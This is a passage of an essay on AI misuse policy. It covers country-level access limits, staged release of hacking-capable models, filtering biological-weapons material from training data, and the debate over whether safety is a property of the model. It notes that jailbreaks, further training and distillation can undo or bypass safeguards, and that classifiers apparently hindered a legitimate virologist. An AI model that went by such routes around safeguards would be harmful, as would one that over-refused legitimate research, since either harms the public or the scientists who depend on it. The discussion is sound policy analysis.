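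Scientists in unsupported countries are harmed more. Most of the state-linked research in Anthropic's 30-day review was ordinary civilian science. A new strain of bird flu could first appear in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve, where the scientists best placed to study it would have no access. A delay in recognising that strain would hurt people everywhere.

Companies exclude whole countries partly because unfamiliar laboratories are hard to check and a government can direct its scientists' work. But nationality is a crude test, as the June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed.

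IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI is also tightening its restrictions on high-risk organisations and countries. Such rules push some honest scientists towards resellers, as the virology platform showed, and the provider then knows less about them than if it had given them access. Companies could reduce the damage by assessing individual laboratories in these countries. These assessments would cost money and sometimes be mistaken, but they seem worth trying for research on natural outbreaks.

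### Giving defenders a head start

Enforcement often fails because the harm is done before anyone acts. Staged release gives defenders time by letting them use a model before attackers can. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of Daybreak organisations first and planned to offer it to paying ChatGPT customers and developers within days. OpenAI kept the model's strongest hacking capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

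Defenders can't fix many flaws in a few days. If, for example, they can fix 5% of the remaining flaws in their software each week, they will have fixed 19% after four weeks and 74% after six months. The longer restriction on Astra's strongest capabilities therefore matters much more than the few days between customers. It lasts until somebody jailbreaks the public version or gets an equally capable model elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking, which gives a rough idea of how long that might take.

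Defenders can find many flaws in that time. OpenAI introduced GPT‑6 Cyber on 5 November for a limited group of customers. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which draws on reporting by CyberScoop and TechCrunch, the model found at least 81 unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and 948 in the kernel of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. CyberScoop says OpenAI developed exploits for all 948, while TechCrunch calls them potential issues.

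TechCrunch put the cost of the search at $1.2 million, or roughly $1,270 for each flaw in Linux. Many criminals could afford to look for one at that price, so it matters who searches first. But the software's owners also have to install the repairs, and a hospital may take months to do so.

The same article says that some security researchers complained about OpenAI's limits on Daybreak Blue, which they think put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards. Their complaint is reasonable for tasks that open-weight models can already do. For tasks that only the newest closed models can do, attackers don't yet have that advantage, and giving more people access makes it more likely that someone will leak it.

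Staged release should help less against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. A software company can send out a fix within days of finding a flaw, but a new vaccine takes much longer to develop and test, and its makers would have to guess which pathogen an attacker will choose.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, it can control what the model learns. After publication, it can no longer filter requests or check identities. If it removes dangerous documents from the training data, the model learns much less that a jailbreak could expose. Greenblatt and Shlegeris proposed this for biology. Clifford notes that OpenAI had already removed sexual and violent material from the training data of its image model DALL-E 3.

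The most encouraging experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject and left their performance on unrelated tasks about the same. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant text. This was far less effective than it was on models whose developers had added safeguards after training.

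A model trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore works best against people who don't know what to look for. It would do much less to hinder a trained biologist who already has the right papers.

Results elsewhere are mixed. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt to filter the training data for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. They think how the filtering is done may matter, but developers seldom publish enough detail for outsiders to compare methods. On current evidence, filtering works better when it removes a whole scientific field than when it targets a narrow topic or a general tendency such as rudeness.

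That makes hacking a difficult case, because a model trained without material on breaking into software can't do much to defend it. Biology has a similar problem on a smaller scale, since a model trained without virology can't help a virologist. O'Brien and colleagues' filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but removed many harmless documents. A developer that finds a mistake only after training may have to start again, which would be very expensive for a large model.

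Nobody knows how well filtering works on the largest models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filtering. They also ask whether a model could work out dangerous knowledge from harmless documents. Anthropic claims that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, can give it dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when those answers contain little about either subject. Anthropic's September report gives no experimental details, but if the claim is right, a developer that filtered its documents carefully could undo some of the benefit by distilling another model.

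Casper and colleagues warn that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards. Filtering makes this slower and more expensive, which should stop most people working alone from doing it, but they can still download a copy that someone else has altered.

### Is safety a property of the model?

In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that developers were wrong to look for safety in the model itself. Their essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, compares a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

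Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email might say only that a project is due tomorrow and ask the reader to click. The harm comes from the linked page, which the model has no access to, so a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. They make the same argument about biology, where most of an attacker's questions would be about ordinary laboratory work, and about propaganda, which can consist of true statements in a misleading context.

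One argument is that defences belong mainly downstream, where attackers use what the model produced. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites can stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. In biology, companies that make DNA to order can check what customers are buying. Such defences also work against open-weight models and against attackers who use no AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which a model should refuse to produce because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They first put intimate images made without consent in the same group, then corrected themselves after a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person consented. They still think refusing to make any nude images is an acceptable tradeoff, while refusing to write any emails is not. It seems right to judge any classifier this way, by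 how much legitimate use a refusal would block.

In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it is far easier to identify misuse afterwards than to build safety into a model, because an analyst can look at hundreds of queries from one account and may also see the resulting attack. They add that suspension or prosecution might deter people, but that developers had published too little to show how well monitoring worked. Evidence since then supports their view for large operations, but much less so when an attacker sends only five queries, spreads queries over several accounts or lives beyond the reach of the police.

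Their argument also explains why trusted access can help. From a request for an exploit alone, a model can't distinguish a penetration tester from a thief, but a company that has checked the customer's identity and contract has some of the missing context. This check happens outside the model, as they recommend, but still before the model answers.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a longer essay by the same two authors, again argues that defences against misuse belong mainly downstream, and that governments should make society more resilient instead of trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. This approach suits phishing well, since people already have working defences and one failure is rarely a disaster. It is riskier for a pandemic, where a single failure could kill millions before anyone adapted.

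Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safeguards make sense in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. Since Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted exceptions, the disagreement is partly about how many there are. The bird flu case suggests at least one more exception. The classifiers on Claude's stronger models were separate from the models, but they acted on the request without knowing what the scientist would do with the answer, and they seem to have reduced the help he got.

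Engineers in other fields can usually apply safety controls at more than one stage. A carmaker can test the brakes in the factory and also restrict where the car may drive. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts testing whether a general model will explain how to make a bomb with traditional safety engineering, which assesses a self-driving car for particular roads and weather.

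Downstream defences also shift the burden of misuse onto other people. When anyone can make a convincing fake video, everyone has to work harder to check what is real. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should bear some of this burden, since they profit from the beneficial uses, but see no legal means of making them do so. As a first step, they propose requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Shavell's argument for regulation before harm supports such a rule when attackers couldn't pay for the damage. But the rule would not reach someone who runs a model at home, so hospitals and other likely victims would still need their own defences.
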